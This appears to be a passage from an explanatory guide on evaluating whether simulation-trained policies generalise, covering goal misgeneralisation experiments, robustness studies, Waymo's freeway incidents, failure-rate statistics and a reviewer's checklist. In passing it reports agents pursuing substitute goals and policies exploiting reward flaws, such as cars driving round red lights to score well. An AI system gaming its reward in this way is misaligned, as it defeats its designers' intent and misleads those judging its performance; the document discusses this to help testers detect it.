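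An agent can learn a substitute goal even if it doesn't perfectly match the right one. In another experiment, an agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. There were twice as many chests as keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. A tester should therefore also change the proportions of familiar objects.

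Sometimes the training levels don't determine the right answer. In one of the mouse's mazes, the goal was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the mouse had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so both choices were consistent with it. The developer has to decide which feature matters and add levels where only that feature identifies the goal.

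Recording what a policy does when it fails also helps. Langosco and colleagues counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that reached the end of the level without the coin. More practice might help an agent that gets stuck, but an agent that skilfully reaches the wrong place needs different scenarios. They also proposed a formal way to make this distinction, which compares how probable the agent's moves would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable they would be under an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

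No list of correlations is complete, so a test can contain the same correlation that the policy relied on in training. If the test generator also puts every address near a street lamp, the test can't reveal that the car depends on the lamps.

### Conditions outside the trained range

A policy can have the right goal and still lack the skill to reach it under new conditions. Packer and colleagues measured how much success falls in six simulated control tasks, using the fixed, random and extreme versions of each task. They trained every policy for 15,000 episodes and tested it on 1,000. These are average success rates in per cent:

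| Training method | Fixed settings in training and test | Random settings in training and test | Test outside the training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, a standard method | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO, a standard method | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| PPO, concentrating on its worst episodes | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| PPO, on a one-legged hopping robot only | 86 | 40 | 10 |

Plain training on random settings worked fairly well for new settings from the same range. Success was lower outside that range, by an amount that varied widely between tasks. Concentrating on the worst tenth of episodes helped PPO on three tasks and hurt it on the other three. When Packer and colleagues combined the same idea with A2C, the agent generally failed to learn even the fixed tasks.

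The last column combines three success rates: policies trained on fixed settings and tested on random ones, the same policies tested on extreme settings, and policies trained on random settings and tested on extreme ones. Packer and colleagues took the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three rates multiplied together. Rates of 60%, 20% and 90% would give about 48%, and so would three rates of 48%, so the column doesn't show how well policies trained on random settings handle extreme ones. Packer and colleagues also chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on fixed settings would struggle with the random version and fail in the extreme one, which accounts for part of the drop.

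Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of variation depends on what varies. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with PPO and tested it with different body masses, friction, gravity and wind. Varying these properties in training gave no clear benefit. With moderate changes in the test, the walker scored 2,985 after varied training and 3,229 after fixed training. With larger changes, it scored about 2,465 after either kind of training. Adding random errors to the walker's actions during training, however, raised its score from 2,096 to 3,044 in tests with equally large errors, and from 920 to 1,952 in tests with errors twice as large.

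Across all five tasks, training with varied physics tended to make policies more robust to new physics, and often to sensor and action noise as well. So varying some conditions in training can make a policy more robust to changes in others that stayed fixed, but a developer has to measure whether it does.

Training return was a poor guide to robustness. Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants of PPO on five tasks with four kinds of disturbance, and calculated the correlation between training return and robustness for each of the 20 combinations of task and disturbance. The correlation was negative in 18 of them. Each correlation is imprecise because it rests on only seven variants, but choosing the variant with the highest training return would often have meant choosing a fragile one.

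In Jestel and colleagues' 2026 experiment with a robot on four kinds of map, the policy trained in open spaces solved nearly every new open-space map but failed in mazes. A tester who held out only random seeds would have missed that failure.

#### Holding out a whole axis

To find out how well a training method copes with something its simulator leaves out, a developer can leave something out deliberately. Suppose the delivery team's simulator varies five properties, and a car trained on all of them averages 92. The team trains five more cars, each with one property fixed, and tests each car on trips where that property varies. These returns are invented:

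| Property fixed in training | Return on trips where it varies |
|---|---|
| Parked vehicles | 90 |
| Road grip | 86 |
| Weather | 81 |
| Behaviour of other drivers | 63 |
| Street layout | 44 |

The car that trained with the same parked vehicles on every trip does almost as well as the car that trained with everything varied. It has probably learned to steer round obstacles from the variety of streets. Varying the rest of the simulator doesn't make up for fixed streets or fixed drivers. If the team later learns that the new city has trams, it should ask whether a tram is more like a parked van or a driver who behaves in a new way, and it shouldn't count on a score near 90.

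These five results describe the training method rather than the car the company will use, which trained on all five properties. The team can test that car on a new axis only by permanently keeping that axis out of its training, though the car would probably be better with the extra practice. A reasonable compromise is to reserve a few conditions that are unusual but not dangerous, such as a street market, and use them only for the final test.

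Like the developer's own simulator, a public benchmark can fail to reveal a policy's weaknesses. In BehaviorBench's comparison, for example, a planner could earn most of the points on a standard driving benchmark without handling other drivers well.

### Errors that every scenario shares

More scenarios reduce the part of the error that comes from having seen too few. They do nothing about an error that is present in all of them. Write the simulated return as the real return plus an error b:

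$$R_{\text{sim}}(\pi, c) = R_{\text{real}}(\pi, c) + b(\pi, c)$$

Averaging over more scenarios gives a more precise estimate of the simulated return, but it doesn't shrink the average of b, the amount by which the simulated return exceeds the real one. Training widens this gap because it selects policies with a high simulated return, and a large b is one way to get one.

Suppose that in the simulator where pedestrians always step back from the kerb, a car that slows down for them averages 80 points and a car that never slows down averages 95. On the street, the first car still averages 80, but the second averages 20. If returns on single trips have a standard deviation of 30 points, a comparison over 10 simulated trips per car will rank the car that never slows down higher about 87% of the time. Over 1,000 trips per car, it will do so practically every time. Testing on held-out simulated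 trips gives the same wrong ranking, because pedestrians always step back in those trips too.

Randomising the pedestrians' behaviour would fix this error, but the developer has to notice it first. That requires running the policy in a second simulator that doesn't share the error, or in the real world.

Testing a policy in a second simulator is cheaper and safer than testing it on the street, and can still reveal problems. For example, only testing in CARLA revealed the steering problem in Sisask and colleagues' policies. If a policy does well in one simulator and badly in another, at least one simulator is inaccurate in a way that affects performance, and the developer can look for the error. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence, since both may use the same physics engine or the same recordings of traffic. Only real trials can reveal an error that both simulators share, and only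 under the conditions tested.

Errors in the reward need a different check. If the second simulator uses the same reward function, a policy that exploits a flaw in it may score well in both simulators while doing something its designer didn't want, as the cars that drove round red lights could. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, which a low score can reveal. Once someone has moved the coin, an agent that runs past it gets a low reward.

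The developer therefore has to measure success without using the reward. For the delivery car, that could mean counting the parcels customers received, checking traffic violations with separate software, and watching recordings of trips with unusually high returns. Regret-based selection doesn't remove the need for this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare levels that separate the goals, but acknowledges that rewards may be wrong in such cases. If they are, selecting those levels more often would give the policy more practice at the wrong behaviour.

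### Waymo on city streets and freeways

Waymo's driverless taxis have an excellent average record, but it hides repeated failures in a rare situation. Waymo's system is more than a policy trained in simulation, so its record doesn't test whether varied training improves generalisation.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo found that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers in the same areas. The rates were 0.67 and 3.77 per million miles, or about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020 over the full distance. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent. Waymo considers the mileage still too small to compare fatal crashes separately.

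The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result for about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove between 2021 and 2024. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police. Results differed between cities, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

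Both comparisons cover city streets. Waymo's leaves out freeways because its cars have driven too few miles on them, and it covers only cities without appreciable snow. The institute's data also contain no freeway driving, and Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers.

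Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Its staff expected freeways to bring different problems. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, quotes one of its chief executives as saying that "the edge cases are different" there, and a software director mentioned construction and police activity as examples. Both later caused trouble:

- **April and May 2026.** Cars failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.
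- **July.** The cars returned to freeways after the company had made changes, as Engadget reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.
- **5 and 6 November.** Three cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. The dates come from the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).
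- **11 November.** California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

The crash figures don't contradict the ban, because they end in June and exclude freeways. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they wouldn't have counted as injury crashes even if the figures had included freeways. A car can drive into a closed work zone many times before it hits anyone, and regulators would rather not wait for the crash statistics.

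In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator that can create rare situations, such as a tornado, an elephant or a flooded residential street. It generates both camera images and the readings of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo says that its system drives billions of miles in virtual worlds and masters complex situations there long before it encounters them on public roads.

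Even so, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were driving into flooded streets, CBS News reports. This doesn't show that the simulated floods were useless, because the company doesn't say how many such scenes it used, whether it used them for training or only for testing, or how the cars performed in them. But being able to simulate a situation is no evidence that a system can handle it. Someone assessing the cars would need results for construction closures specifically, from simulation and from supervised driving, before and after Waymo's summer changes.

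### What a run of clean trips proves

Suppose the delivery car completes n test trips without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trips are independent, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean trips, the limit is 0.3%. A car that fails on 3 trips in 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of passing such a test without a failure, and a company that makes 10,000 deliveries a day with it would have about 30 failures a day. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the team needs 30,000 clean trips. One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

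The formula makes assumptions that real tests often violate:

- **The trips are independent.** If the 1,000 trips are 50 routes with 20 random seeds each, and the seed hardly affects the outcome, the test is worth little more than 50 trips. The limit is then about 6%.
- **The policy stays the same.** A clean run by last month's version doesn't establish a limit for this month's.
- **The team doesn't keep trying until it passes.** Suppose it tests 20 versions that all fail on 0.3% of trips, each on 1,000 new trips. The chance that at least one version has a clean run is about 64%.
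- **The test trips come from the same distribution as the real ones.** This is the most important assumption and the hardest to satisfy.

To see how much the last one matters, suppose the test leaves out a condition that occurs on 2% of real trips, such as a street closed for roadworks. The car fails on 30% of those trips and on 0.1% of all others. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.02 \times 0.30 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.007$$

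or 0.7%, seven times the tested rate. About 86% of its failures come from the 2% of trips with the untested condition. A larger test wouldn't reveal this. With 100 failures in 100,000 test trips, the team would calculate a 95% interval of roughly 0.08% to 0.12%, which is narrow and nowhere near the true figure.

The team can still put an upper limit on the car's overall failure rate by estimating what fraction of real trips fall outside its tests. If the tested failure rate is p and a fraction q of real trips involve something untested, the overall rate can't exceed (1 − q)p + q, even if the car fails on every untested trip. With p at 0.1% and q at 2%, that limit is about 2.1%. The team can estimate q by taking a random sample of trips from the logs of human-driven vehicles and counting those with an event that the simulator can't produce.

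Testing a known rare condition takes fewer trips if the team sets it up than if it waits for the condition to occur. If a road closure affects 1 trip in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 random trips contain none. But the team can set up 300 different closures, in simulation or on a test track. If the car handles them all, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate at closures is 1%, so closures account for at most about one failure per million trips. Establishing the same limit for failures of all kinds would take 3 million random trips without a failure. The calculation holds only if the 300 closures resemble real ones, including those with a missing sign or a worker waving traffic through.

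None of these calculations applies to an opponent who looks for weaknesses, as the attacks on superhuman Go programs demonstrated.

### Reading a claim that a policy generalises

These checks are listed roughly in order of effort, starting with the easiest. The early ones require only the published description of the test, and a bad answer to one of them can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Find out what the tester held out.** If only the random seeds were new, check whether a new seed changes the scenario or just the noise. New scenarios from the same generator support a claim about that generator and nothing wider.
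2. **Look for the return on held-out scenarios.** A small generalisation gap or a high training return can't replace it.
3. **Compare the score with simple alternatives.** These should include a policy that ignores the goal, like the agent with the invisible coin, and a basic rule-based one. If they score nearly as well, the test says little about the policy.
4. **List what always accompanied the goal in training.** For each item, look for a test that separates it from the goal. If there is none, assume that the policy may be pursuing the wrong one.
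5. **Write down every axis that training varied, with its range.** Then go through the conditions of the intended use and mark each as inside the range, outside it, or missing from the simulator altogether.
6. **Ask for results by condition.** An average over all trips can hide a total failure on roundabouts, and a crash rate can hide cars that enter closed roads without hitting anything.
7. **Check who or what decided that an episode was a success.** If it was the training reward, ask for a measure that doesn't depend on it.
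8. **Look for a test outside the training simulator.** Real trials count for most. A second simulator is useful if other people built it from different data.
9. **Count the independent trips and the failures.** With no failures, divide 3 by the number of trips. Ask how many earlier versions took the same test.
10. **Estimate the share of real trips with untested conditions.** Add it to the tested failure rate as a worst case, and decide whether the result would be acceptable.
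11. **Ask whether anyone tried to make the policy fail.** If people could gain from its failures, someone should have trained an opponent against the finished version.
12. **Find out what happens in a situation that the policy doesn't recognise.** A delivery car that stops safely and calls for help can go into use with less evidence than one that drives on, provided that the developer has tested the stopping as well.
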